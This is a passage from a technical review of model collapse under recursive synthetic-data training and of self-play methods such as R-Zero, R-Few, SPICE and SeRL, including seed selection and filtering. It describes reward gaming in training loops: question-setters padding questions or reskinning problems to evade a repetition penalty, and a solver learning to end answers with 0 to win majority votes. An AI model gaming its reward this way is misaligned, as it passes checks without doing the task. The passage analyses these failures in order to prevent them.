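where q is the source of the outside data and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model's distribution fits q. The model then keeps moving around near the truth, provided these values add up to a finite total. Jangjoo and colleagues confirmed the formula by simulation, including one run for a model of ten two-way switches that trained on 50 of its own samples and one outside sample a round.

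They call it surprising that one human data point is enough even when the number of generated samples grows without limit. The bell curve helps explain why. As n grows, the term k(k + 1)/n disappears and the expected variance settles at 2k/(2k + 1). With one human number per round, the variance settles at about two thirds, whether there are 99 other numbers or a million. A larger sample weakens the human number's influence but reduces the sampling error in the same proportion, so it changes only how quickly the variance settles.

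The outside point has to arrive in every round. As an alternative, Jangjoo and colleagues considered a prior, which acts as a form of regularisation by building a preference for certain parameter values into the fitting method. In the switch model, a prior prevented collapse without any outside data. In the Poisson model, an exponential prior alone failed and the average count shrank to zero, but a little outside data prevented this. They conclude that the effect depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data. King's College London's May press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), reported a belief that one point could prevent collapse "in all cases", but the mathematics doesn't support that claim.

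A loop that avoids collapse in this sense can still have a large error. With one human number in 100, the expected squared error of the centre is 0.34, compared with 0.01 for a single fit to 100 human numbers with no loop.

Jangjoo and colleagues warn that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. For example, suppose a model keeps a separate frequency for every possible text. If a text is missing from one round's sample, its frequency drops to zero and the model never produces it again. Suppose also that people almost never write the same text twice, and that each round's 100 texts include one new human text. The chance that two samples from the model are identical then settles at 34%, from the same expression as before, 1/(2k + 1 − k(k + 1)/n), with k = 1 and n = 100. The loop hasn't technically collapsed, but it has no more variety than a choice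 among three equally likely texts. Ten human texts per round reduce the chance to 5%.

This picture is too pessimistic for a language model, which can learn from one text how to write similar ones. Still, a single human number helps to correct both the mean and the spread of a fitted bell curve, while a sentence about fractions carries almost no information about how people discuss prime numbers. The human data in a language model's training mix therefore have to cover everything the model should keep.

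### A share that vanishes and a ratio that explodes

Barzilai and Shamir proved a much more reassuring result for loops that accumulate data. They assume maximum likelihood fitting, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. With n samples a round and d parameters, the distance between the fitted parameters and the true ones stays, with probability at least 1 − δ, below a constant times

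√(ln(4d/δ) / n)

The number of rounds T does not appear in this bound. It matters only because n has to grow with T, and growth as a power of log T is enough. The human share of the data, 1/T, can therefore approach zero while the model remains accurate.

The proof requires smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters changes the probabilities only slightly. It also requires data that can be used to tell neighbouring parameter settings apart. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately, but the constant depends on the network and they don't estimate it for a language model.

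They also show that without smoothness, the second model can be badly wrong even though all the human data are still in the training set. In their example, the first model, fitted to human data, is almost perfect but puts a weight of about 1/n on a distant region with no human data. When that model generates n samples, there is a fair chance that at least one lands there. The family of curves includes extremely narrow spikes, and a spike on that stray point makes it enormously probable, so the second fit moves to the spike and distorts the rest of the curve. The example is artificial, but it disproves the claim that accumulation always prevents collapse.

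Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, come to a far more demanding conclusion. Their model is a list of probabilities for n possible outcomes. All data accumulate, and every round adds μ new human items for each generated one. In the long run the probabilities θ follow

dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

Here θ₀ is the human distribution and ε is training error. The function τ describes the effect of the sampling temperature T, which makes likely outcomes even more likely when it is below 1.

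Earlier work on this equation measured errors by ordinary straight-line distance, which is misleading when there are many outcomes. Take two models that spread their probability evenly over opposite halves of 10,000 outcomes. They never produce the same outcome, yet the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher–Rao distance, which for these two models has its maximum value, π/2, however many outcomes there are. Using it, they prove that the loop stays near a stable mixture if μ is large enough. Even with no training error, their threshold is above

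2 / (T δ θ_min)

where δ is the human probability of the rarest outcome and θ_min is its probability in the stable mixture. For 100 equally likely outcomes and a temperature of 1, that means more than 20,000 human items for every generated one.

Marchi and colleagues' theorem gives an amount of human data that is sufficient to prevent collapse, but they don't show that a loop with less would fail. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that preventing collapse requires more human data than earlier work implied. Judging by their equation, much less can be enough. At a temperature of 1, τ(θ) equals θ, so without training error only μ(θ₀ − θ) remains, and the model approaches the human distribution for any μ above zero. At lower temperatures, the amount of human data matters. When all outcomes are equally likely in the human data, small departures from that balance die out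 if the human share of each round's new data exceeds 1 − T, which is 10% at a temperature of 0.9 and 30% at 0.7. This calculation covers only small departures, whereas the theorem covers any starting point, but the gap between 10% and a ratio of 20,000 to one shows how conservative the theorem is.

### Why the results disagree

Dohmatob and others reached what looks like the harshest conclusion. According to the summary in *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), models collapse with as little as 1% synthetic data, and neither a larger model nor a larger dataset reliably prevents this. Barzilai and Shamir point out that the result concerns a single training run with no loop. In that run, part of the training data carries labels from a source that differs systematically from the truth.

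Even 1% contamination can matter in a large dataset. Suppose you estimate an average from data with variance 1, and 1% of the data come from a source whose average is off by 1. This shifts the estimate by 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the expected squared error. Sampling error adds the same amount with 10,000 data points and much more with far fewer, so the contamination hardly matters in a small dataset. With a million points, sampling error adds only 0.000001, and almost all the remaining error comes from the contamination. More data from the same mixture can't remove it.

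So "collapse" covers several different outcomes here, and the training data enter in different ways.

| Result | How data enter | What counts as failure | Human data involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jangjoo and colleagues | The model's new samples replace the old, plus a few outside points | The model gets stuck with little or no variety | One point per round can be enough |
| Xu and colleagues | Ever larger generated samples replace the old | Error grows without limit | Only the original dataset |
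| Barzilai and Shamir | Everything accumulates | The model ends up far from the truth | Only the original dataset, for smooth models |
| Bertrand and others | Human data plus the latest model's output | Training becomes unstable | A majority |
| Marchi and colleagues | Everything accumulates, with new human data each round | The model isn't sure to stay near a stable mixture | A ratio that rises steeply with the number of outcomes |
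| Dohmatob and others | One run, with some labels from a biased source | More data stop reducing the error | No synthetic share is clearly safe |

Most of these results can be true together. A loop can avoid getting stuck and still be inaccurate, as the bell curve with one human number per round shows. It can also keep its error within a fixed limit without ever improving on its first model. Bounded error is therefore a low standard for developers who run a loop to improve a model.

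The safest choice is to keep all the original human data and add generated data to it. This requires little beyond storage and longer training runs, and it has the best theoretical guarantees. None of the theories provides a mixing ratio for language models, because each ratio depends on quantities nobody has measured for these models, such as the probability of the rarest text worth keeping.

### Experiments with language models

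Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested a loop in which the human share of the training data fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added the same amount of new human text each time. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with about a billion weights. Their remedy, truncated cross-entropy, reached the news in September 2026 through a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary training learns from every token, but this method ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9, on the grounds that the model is likely to have generated such tokens itself.

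The paper's headline claim is that truncation lets models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. This figure comes from a test of how well a model remembers facts from the first portion of text, which the loop rewrote at every stage. Accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second generations with ordinary training, and after three generations with truncation. However, the paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

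The broader benchmarks are less encouraging. On Wikipedia text, the Llama model's average score fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with ordinary training and from 67.8% to 61.1% with truncation. Scores were higher throughout with truncation, but they fell by about the same amount. Truncation needs no human labour and may be worth using, but these results don't show that it can replace human data.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested a high human share and found that its effect was less simple than the theory suggests. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its own answers, repeating this for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the model became overconfident. When they corrected its confidence scores at the start without updating the correction later, its average confidence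 ended up 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy. Accuracy on the fifth of answers it was most confident in fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

They then replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers from the question datasets, an indirect form of human input. Accuracy was again about the same, at 56.9%, but confidence went too far the other way and ended 19 points below accuracy. Readjusting a single number in each round corrected most of this without labels. Five rounds had reduced accuracy so little that the reference answers had little to correct, so the similar accuracy isn't evidence against mixing in human data over longer runs. Because confidence shifted while accuracy barely changed, developers who change the mix should check both.

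Much of the overconfidence arose because the program trained on each answer twice and its sampling method cut off unlikely tokens. Fixing this required no human data. When the researchers trained on each answer once and sampled from the model's full distribution, the average uncertainty in its answers stayed flat over four rounds instead of falling by 60%. They ran this version only once, but theory supports the result because training on exact samples from a model's own distribution produces an average update of zero. For a similar reason, lower sampling temperatures raised the need for human data in the equation used by Marchi and colleagues. Before paying for more human text, developers can check whether their sampling settings are narrowing the range of the model's answers.

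### Whether the outside input has to be human data

Hector Zenil, a computer scientist, argues that self-training must degenerate without outside input. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a related result, that errors grow exponentially unless the training mix includes enough real data or the training loop has some other protection. The bell curve example fits this claim as long as each round replaces the data with a sample of the same size.

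However, it does not always hold. Xu and colleagues keep the error bounded without new human data by using growing samples. Fu and colleagues propose keeping only the generated data in which the model is confident, and prove that this prevents collapse in the setting they analyse. This may not work in practice. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of each round's answers, and overconfidence got worse.

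A narrower version of Zenil's claim is easier to defend. If a model trains on exact, unselected samples of its own output, the update is zero on average, so the model doesn't systematically learn anything new. Selecting samples by vote or confidence changes the model, but mainly by making the answers it already gives more likely.

A common reply to Zenil is that a verifier is also outside input. A program that multiplies 17 by 24 and rejects a model's answer of 398 adds information in every round, even though nobody writes new text. Loops with answer keys, code interpreters or proof checkers therefore fall outside his claim, and their success doesn't refute it. If the verifier makes mistakes, long training can pull the model towards those mistakes.

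A verifier also can't fully replace human data. The multiplication program can reject every wrong product, but it can't detect that the model has stopped writing problems about fractions. Human examples can bring such problems back, which is one reason Yu and colleagues keep anchor data in their self-play loop.

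## Choosing seed examples and source texts for generated problems

In self-play, the question-setter's prompt strongly influences which problems the solver sees. If the question-setter has stopped writing problems about fractions, developers can add a few human-written ones to its prompt as seeds. They can also give it a textbook chapter on fractions and ask for questions based on it.

Generating problems from seed examples is older than self-play with language models. In Self-Instruct, a 2022 method by Wang and others, a model read a few examples from a small seed set and wrote new tasks like them, and simple rules removed poor or repetitive ones. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPICE* that the result was a fixed dataset. A self-play loop, by contrast, keeps writing new questions as the solver changes, so a gap in the seeds can widen from round to round.

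In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured how seeds affect the variety of generated questions. They generated 1,000 questions under each of several conditions and computed a Vendi score for each set, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item it contains. Without seeds, the highest reported score was 12.0, from DeepSeek-V4. A reference set of 175 Self-Instruct seeds scored 20.0, and questions from prompts that drew on the whole seed set scored 29.1. Questions from prompts that expanded a single seed or a handful of examples were about as varied as the seeds themselves. The experiment only generated and scored questions, so it doesn't show that a solver would learn more from the more varied set.

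### Why generated questions become longer and more alike

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of problems, and only within one batch. A question-setter can therefore avoid the penalty by giving the same problem a new setting. For example, one problem might describe a farmer whose 20 chickens and rabbits have 56 legs between them, and another a car park where 20 motorcycles and cars have 56 wheels. The wording hardly overlaps, but both problems need the same pair of equations and have the answer 8 (rabbits or cars).

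The question-setter can also raise its reward by writing longer questions. An extra paragraph about the weather adds new word pairs, which lowers the measured overlap, and may confuse the solver enough to bring its agreement closer to one half. Both effects raise the reward without making the mathematics richer. This would explain why R-Zero's questions first lost variety and then became much longer.

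A batch-level penalty also can't detect questions repeated from earlier rounds. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, had GPT-4o compare each new R-Zero question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share judged equivalent to at least one of them rose from 71% to 84% as the loop went on, even though the repetition penalty was falling, which on its own would have suggested that variety was improving.

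### How R-Few uses human examples

R-Few, the anchor-data method of Yu and colleagues, builds on R-Zero's code. For each prompt, the program draws zero to five anchors at random to serve as examples. It prompts the question-setter for a new problem that fewer than 30% of college students could solve, from any high-school or university subject, and encourages it to go beyond the examples. If all six numbers are equally likely, one prompt in six has no anchors. The question-setter then works much as it does in R-Zero, which leaves room for problems unlike any anchor.

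The question-setter's reward is the same as in R-Zero. The base models sometimes failed to follow the required format when the prompt grew longer, so the researchers first gave the question-setter a short round of supervised fine-tuning on it.

The solver then attempts the new questions and the anchors eight times each, and the program selects those of medium difficulty, using limits of 0.3 and 0.7. The paper describes these limits in two incompatible ways. Its formula applies them to the pass rate, which keeps questions that the solver answered correctly three, four or five times out of eight. Its text calls them quantiles, which would keep the middle 40% of questions ranked by pass rate, however easy they all were. The difference matters more as the solver improves, because a question with a true pass rate of 90% would be selected under the pass-rate rule only about 4% of the time, so most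 anchors would eventually drop out of the solver's training.

The solver gets one reward for matching the majority answer and another, with a weight of 2, for matching the answer in the anchor data. Yu and colleagues say that the extra weight prevents the solver from forgetting the scarce human examples. It probably has a different effect under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so multiplying every reward for a question by the same number doesn't change the advantages. Suppose five of eight attempts are right and the majority answer matches the human answer. If the formula's other weights are 1, and ignoring a small reward for formatting, each right attempt gets 3 instead of 1, but the advantages remain +0.77 and −1.29.

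The weight on the human answer matters when the vote is wrong. Suppose four attempts share a wrong answer, three are right and one gives something else. The popular mistake gets a reward of 1 and the right answer gets 2, which gives advantages of −0.38 and +1.13. If the human answer had a weight of only 1, both advantages would be +0.38, and the update would reinforce the mistake along with the right answer. The human label can therefore override the vote on the anchors, but the solver still depends on the vote alone for generated questions.

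Training alternates between five steps for the question-setter and ten for the solver, for totals of 50 and 100 steps respectively. One update barely changes the solver's ability, so writing new questions after every step would waste computing power. The solver's reward falls sharply with each new, harder set of questions.

### What the human examples bought

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion weights and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. They compared the results with those of General-Reasoner, a method by Ma and others that trains on the full set of 232,000 questions and answers.

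| Method | Human-made questions and answers | Average, 4B model | Average, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement over the starting models came without any anchors. R-Zero alone accounted for 6.3 of the 8.8 points gained by the smaller model and 3.8 of the 6.8 gained by the larger one. The first 2,300 examples added 1.7 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one, and the next 9,300 added 0.8 and 1.6. GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 63% of that second gain for the smaller model and 42% for the larger one.

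With 5% of the data, the larger R-Few model finished 0.7 points ahead of General-Reasoner. This lead depends on AMC, a set of competition problems on which R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. Without AMC, R-Few averages 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9, so it is safer to say that the larger model did about as well as General-Reasoner. The smaller model stayed 3.6 points behind.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.0 points over R-Zero "on math tasks", but that is the gain over all nine benchmarks, and the gain on the five mathematics benchmarks is 3.4. The text also states that leaving the question-setter untrained lowers scores by 1.9 points in mathematics and 1.0 in general reasoning. In the paper's table, those losses are 3.0 and 1.5, and the smaller figures are for the version without the formatting warm-up. These errors don't affect the main result. More seriously, the text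 describes a reward for questions that resemble the anchors, measured by similarity between numerical representations of the two, but the printed formula has no such term. Anyone trying to reproduce R-Few needs to know which is right, because that reward would keep the question-setter much closer to the human examples than the prompt does.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the anchors. In the ablations, the researchers switched off question-setter training, the warm-up and the difficulty selection one at a time, but they never removed the human examples from only the prompt or only the solver's training. R-Zero has no anchors, but it also lacks the warm-up and uses a different selection rule, and its original prompt asks only for mathematics. Removing either the warm-up or the difficulty selection lowered the larger model's mathematics score by 1.9 points, which is more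 than half of its 3.4-point lead over R-Zero. Developers could easily test the anchors' effect by running R-Few with generated questions in place of its prompt examples and no anchors in the solver's training, while keeping everything else the same.

The anchors came from the web, so developers can get similar data without paying annotators. But it is unclear what effect 2,300 carefully written and checked problems would have.

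### Stability and steering

The best evidence that R-Few stabilises the training loop is that its questions kept roughly the same variety and length throughout, while R-Zero's did not. Both methods' questions became harder, in that Qwen3-8B-Base got a larger share of them wrong when judged against Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Yu and colleagues attribute the rising difficulty in R-Zero mainly to verbosity and in R-Few to deeper reasoning. They could test this by comparing questions of equal length. Their variety score counts distinct word pairs, so a steady score doesn't rule out questions that repeat the same problem with different objects, such as cars instead of chickens.

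The run also lasted only 100 steps. R-Zero's four-billion-weight model began to decline after 45 solver steps in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so 100 steps are enough to show that R-Few postpones the decline. They are weak evidence about a run of several thousand steps, especially if anchors drop out of the difficulty band as the solver masters them.

Yu and colleagues also drew the anchors from one subject at a time and tested the trained models on 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Anchors generally helped most in their own subject. Mathematics anchors helped most widely, and there were strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics. Developers can thus use a small anchor set to steer a loop, but an unbalanced set will steer it even if they didn't intend that.

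### Drawing questions from documents

Seed examples show a question-setter what a good problem looks like, but any new facts still have to come from the model. SPICE, which Liu and colleagues developed at Meta, takes those facts from documents instead. The same model sets and solves the questions. It reads a passage of up to 5,992 tokens, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, then tries to answer the question without seeing the passage. The collection contains 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half on general subjects. Because the documents don't need ready-made questions or answers, this indirect form of human input takes little human effort.

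The question-setter's reward is again highest when the pass rate is one half, but an attempt now passes if it matches an answer from a document that the solver hasn't read. The reward doesn't depend on whether the attempts agree with one another.

In one example from the paper, the passage gives the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. At step 50, the question-setter asked for the Moon's diameter, which is printed in the passage. At step 480, it described a planet whose moon has the same diameter, is 374,000 km away and produces perfect eclipses, and asked for the planet's distance from its star. The answer is the Earth–Sun distance from the passage, but only because the question-setter chose a suitable distance for the moon. As the questions get harder, their answers depend more on the model's own reasoning as well as the text. The program checks whether the solver matches the extracted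 answer, but not whether that answer follows from the document. Document-based labels may therefore also become less reliable as training proceeds, and Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy figures for them that could be compared with R-Zero's.

Over eleven benchmarks, SPICE raised the four-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 35.8 to 44.9 and the eight-billion-weight model from 43.0 to 48.7. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, it reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Documents added about 3 points, but self-play without them still produced more than half of the gain, much as in R-Few. The researchers also tried a fixed question-setter with 32 billion weights, which read the same documents but didn't learn from the solver's results. Training with it brought the smaller model to 43.0 and the larger one to 45.6. A question-setter that adapts to the solver can apparently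 be more useful than a stronger one that doesn't.

The choice of documents mattered as much as the choice of anchors did in R-Few:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 | 43.2 |
| Half of each | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

The starting model averaged 40.3 in mathematics and 27.9 in general reasoning. Mathematical documents raised the mathematics score by 13 points but general reasoning by only 2, while general documents raised general reasoning by 9 and mathematics by 4. This partly conflicts with the R-Few finding that mathematics transfers most widely. A designer who needs a skill should include material for that skill in the collection rather than rely on transfer.

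On the nine benchmarks that both papers used, SPICE averaged 51.4 with the smaller model, against 50.7 for R-Few with 5% of the data. With the larger model, SPICE averaged 55.4 and R-Few 56.7. These gaps are too small to settle which method is better, because Yu and colleagues took SPICE's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning it, and the two groups' measurements differ. Both groups ran R-Zero on the smaller model, and its average was 46.6 in one paper and 48.2 in the other, a difference more than twice SPICE's lead over R-Few on that model.

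The SPICE results also need an independent rerun because of two odd patterns in the scores. On OctoThinker-8B, another open model, SPICE's score exactly matches the best competing method's on seven of the eleven benchmarks, and those matches involve three different competitors. In a separate test, one row is supposed to show SPICE with only its question-setter reward replaced by that of *Absolute Zero*, but it matches the row for the complete Absolute Zero method on all eleven benchmarks. The first pattern could be chance, though that seems unlikely, and the second looks like a copying error. Neither affects the comparison with and without documents, but both weaken confidence in the exact margins.

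### Variety without human examples

R-Diverse, the method of Li and colleagues, addresses repetition with no seeds or documents. It keeps a memory of the questions that passed the difficulty filter in earlier rounds and deducts a penalty from the reward for a new question that resembles them:

P = ½ max(0, s_max − 0.5) + ½ max(0, s_mean − 0.25)

Here s_max is the similarity to the closest earlier question and s_mean is the average similarity to all of them. A question with an s_max of 0.9 and an s_mean of 0.35 loses 0.25, half of the highest difficulty reward that R-Diverse gives. The first term discourages copies of a single earlier question, and the second discourages questions that resemble many earlier ones.

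To compare questions without relying on their wording, the program has a separate coding model translate each one into a short Python function with neutral variable names. An encoder turns each function into a list of numbers, and the program compares the lists. The chicken and car problems would produce nearly the same function, so the second would receive a penalty. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training data so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

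R-Diverse improved the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in each of five rounds, raising its average score over seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 52.6. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to its starting score. R-Diverse reached 49.6 without the memory component and 50.5 without the comparison of skills.

These results show that human examples aren't the only way to keep a loop going for five rounds, but repetition remains a problem. GPT-4o still classified 53% of R-Diverse's new questions as equivalent to earlier ones, down from 59%. The method also relies on a coding model and an encoder that learned from human-written code, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for subjects that are hard to express as programs. It also reuses old questions with their old pseudo-labels, including any mistakes in those labels.

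A penalty for repetition can push new questions away from familiar ones, but it doesn't determine what they should be about instead. A loop that generates arithmetic questions could satisfy the penalty by moving to fractions or to ever stranger riddles. Human examples and documents provide that guidance. Li and colleagues don't include R-Few in their comparison, and nobody appears to have tested the memory and anchors together, although they should be easy to combine.

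### Starting from a few hundred problems or fewer

*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 problems, without their answers, from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. These seeds were spread evenly over MATH's difficulty levels. Each prompt for generating new problems contained eight examples, two from the seeds and six that the model had already written. The generated examples let the prompt adjust to the model's ability, and the two seeds kept some human material in every prompt. The solver's reward came from a majority vote over 16 attempts.

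The loop trained on 7,500 generated questions in each of three rounds, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 47.6 to 52.6 on MATH-500, a test set from the same collection. Training once on all 7,500 original problems with their answer keys gave 49.7. Because that was a single round of training, the fairer comparison is with the loop's first round, which reached 48.6. Majority voting on the original problems, without answer keys, gave 49.8, so the answer keys contributed almost nothing in this setting. Seeds can replace a large labelled dataset most easily when the model's majority votes are already accurate enough to replace the labels.

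The gains soon stopped. In rounds four to six, the Llama model scored 52.7, 52.1 and 52.0. Its majority-vote accuracy did not rise steadily over the rounds either, which Fang and colleagues interpret as a ceiling set by the underlying model. Generating more questions from the same seeds would probably not have helped.

SeRL depends heavily on its filters, which remove near-copies, questions about pictures, very long or short questions, and questions that are too easy or too hard, judged by how much the model's answers agree. Without the length limits, the Llama model ended at 47.6, the same score it started with. Without the difficulty limits, it scored 11.6. It had learned to end its solutions with 0, even after working out the right answer, because majority voting rewards identical answers. With all the filters in place, the generated questions averaged 57 to 60 tokens, compared with 78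 for the seeds, and varied much less in length. Length limits can stop padding, but they can also remove the long problems that the seeds were meant to represent.

The same recipe worked about as well in medicine. With 500 questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, the Llama model's score on that benchmark rose from 53.4 to 56.9, compared with 57.2 after training on 10,200 labelled questions. Fang and colleagues warn that such loops may amplify biases in the seeds, a particular concern in clinical use, and the MedQA scores can't show whether this happened.

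Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) began the loop in *Socratic-Zero* with 100 MATH questions, but they used much more outside help than that number suggests. They first fine-tuned the solver on 1,500 difficult problems. A fixed teacher model with 235 billion weights then judged the solver's attempts, wrote a new question for each failure and supplied a reference solution. When every attempt at a question failed, the solver trained on the reference solution as the preferred answer. Much of this is ordinary learning from a stronger model, and the seeds mainly serve to start the process.

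The size of the gain is doubtful as well. The final model averages 56.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks, which is 20.2 points above the fine-tuned starting point and about 15 above the two data-generation methods in the same table. The abstract, however, presents the 20.2 points as the gain over earlier data-generation methods. The untrained Qwen3-8B-Base scored 29.9 in this paper and 49.2 on the same benchmarks in the R-Diverse paper, which used different test conditions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the scores were 63.4 and 89.1. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better formatting or more reliable answering under one test procedure.

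| Loop | Starting examples | Other help with questions or answers |
|---|---|---|
| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 questions with answers | None beyond the vote for generated questions |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents, no example questions | Answers taken from the documents |
| R-Diverse | None | A coding model and an encoder to detect repetition |
| SeRL | 500 questions, answers unused | Hand-written filters |
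| Socratic-Zero | 100 questions | 1,500 problems for earlier fine-tuning; a much larger teacher model |

This table does not establish a minimum number of seeds. SeRL used models whose majority votes were already reliable on its subject, and Socratic-Zero used an expensive teacher. For a designer with neither, R-Few's 2,300 examples are a more sensible starting point, though no study has tried its method with fewer.

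### A procedure for picking seeds

Developers should list what the finished model should be able to do before looking for examples. Sampling at random from an existing dataset reproduces that dataset's balance and can miss small topics. A topic that makes up 1% of the data will be absent from 100 random seeds about 37% of the time, and from 500 seeds about 0.7% of the time. Even when the topic is present, it may seldom reach the question-setter, since with zero to five examples per prompt, a 1% topic appears in about one prompt in forty. Setting a quota for each topic ensures that it is among the seeds, and drawing rare topics more often puts them in more prompts. The problems within each topic should also vary in form and length, since the question-setter may imitate those as readily as the subject.

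The next step is for someone to solve the seeds without looking at the recorded answers. In a loop like R-Few, a wrong human answer is worse than a wrong vote, because its extra weight lets it overrule a correct majority. If there are too many seeds to check, a random sample is enough. If all 100 seeds in a sample are correct, the error rate in the whole set is probably below 3%. Checking 100 seeds at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours. When the seeds are only prompt examples, as in SeRL, their answers matter less, but an ambiguous question may still lead to many more like it.

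The next step is to measure difficulty by having the model that will be trained attempt each seed eight or more times and recording the pass rate. Seeds with a pass rate near one half are useful to the solver immediately. Easy ones can still show the question-setter a topic or format, but they teach the solver little. Harder seeds are worth keeping for later rounds, because human examples that stay the same will become easy as the solver improves. When Liu and colleagues held SPICE's question-setter fixed, the pass rate on its questions rose from 55% to 85% over successive versions of the solver.

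The final step is to look for gaps before training begins, by generating about 1,000 questions from the chosen seeds and sorting them by topic and by the method needed to solve them. Topics or methods missing at this stage will probably stay missing, because later prompts and rewards build on what the question-setter already writes. The remedy is to add seeds or documents for the gaps that matter and repeat the test.

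Even well-chosen seeds will leave some gaps. Fang and colleagues note that majority voting may not suit proofs or creative writing, because it needs short answers that a program can compare. A loop that selects questions by vote will discard most such questions, however many examples the prompt contains. These tasks need a different verifier or separate training on human-made data. They also need their own items in the check set, because a check set drawn from the same source as the seeds will have the same gaps.

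## Filtering generated material before training

Seed examples and documents influence what a question-setter writes, but some of its questions will still be unanswerable, and some solutions will be wrong. Developers can keep these out of training by filtering the questions before the solver trains on them, or by filtering the finished solutions.

### What a gate can check

| Check | An item that should fail | How a program can test it |
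|---|---|---|
| Well formed | A coding problem with no test cases | Look for the required parts and apply length limits |
| One answer | "A farmer has 20 chickens and rabbits. How many are rabbits?" | Solve it with a separate program, or have a model judge the wording |
| Repeatable | A program that prints its words in a random order | Run it twice and compare the outputs |
| New | The chickens and rabbits retold as motorcycles and cars | Compare it with earlier problems |
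| Suitable difficulty | A problem the solver always gets right | Count successes over several attempts |

Checking the form of generated material takes little compute and removes many bad examples. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a filter that rejects output it can't parse, overlong text, programs that crash or run out of time, and problems whose test cases are too few, duplicated or all identical. The most common reason for rejection was unusable output, followed by timeouts and too few test cases. The question-setter got a fixed penalty for each rejected problem, and rejections became less common during training.

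A rising acceptance rate shows only that the question-setter has learned to satisfy the filter. The filter in *Explorer-Zero* (2026) requires a task description and a checklist with no redundant steps. Any application or object in the description must have appeared while the question-setter was exploring. Acceptance rose from about 45% to 80%, but the paper relies on separate analyses to show that the tasks were relevant and useful.

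The order of the checks matters too, because an unverified problem that the solver never solves might just as well be broken as too hard. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a program first verifies each problem, and the current solver then attempts it eight times. The filter drops problems that the solver solved every time or never. A verified problem that it never solved is probably too hard for now.

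How strict the filter should be also depends on how the item will be used. *VeriEvol* (2026) admits an item to supervised fine-tuning if its written solution is good. For reinforcement learning, a program must also be able to check the answer, for example by exact match or within a numerical tolerance.

A filter can also keep the question-setter from being rewarded for impossible problems, which earn the maximum if the reward is the solver's failure rate. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a verifier to check each problem, so that only hard but solvable problems can earn a high reward. With this check, a model with four billion weights wrote problems that challenged models with up to 32 billion.

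### A rule written once or a sample read every round

People do the least work when they write a rule and let a program or model apply it. For example, the rubric in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) fits in a short prompt. A model scores unsolvable or contradictory questions from 1 to 3, ambiguous or incomplete ones from 4 to 7, and clear, feasible ones from 8 to 10. The rule's accuracy depends on the model that applies it.

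*Questioning the Questions* (2026) uses labels collected before the loop begins. An annotator, who could be a person or a stronger model, tries to solve questions sampled from five rounds of R-Zero and marks each as valid or invalid. The solver then learns to answer valid questions and reply INVALID to the others, so it can check questions in every later round. It is penalised for rejecting valid questions so that it can't do well by rejecting everything. To check for repetition, the method compares pairs of questions using the original, unchanged model, so the standard doesn't shift as the solver changes.

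People can also read a sample every round. Suppose a loop generates 10,000 items, of which 70% are valid, and a filter passes 95% of the valid items and 20% of the invalid ones (the leak rate). The filter admits 6,650 valid and 600 invalid items, so 8.3% of the 7,250 items in the training set are invalid.

The share of invalid items in the training set can rise as the loop runs, even if the filter's leak rate stays the same. If only 30% of the items are valid in a later round, the same filter admits 2,850 valid and 1,400 invalid ones. The leak rate is still 20%, but 33% of the training set is now invalid. A filter that worked well in the first round may therefore be inadequate by the fifth.

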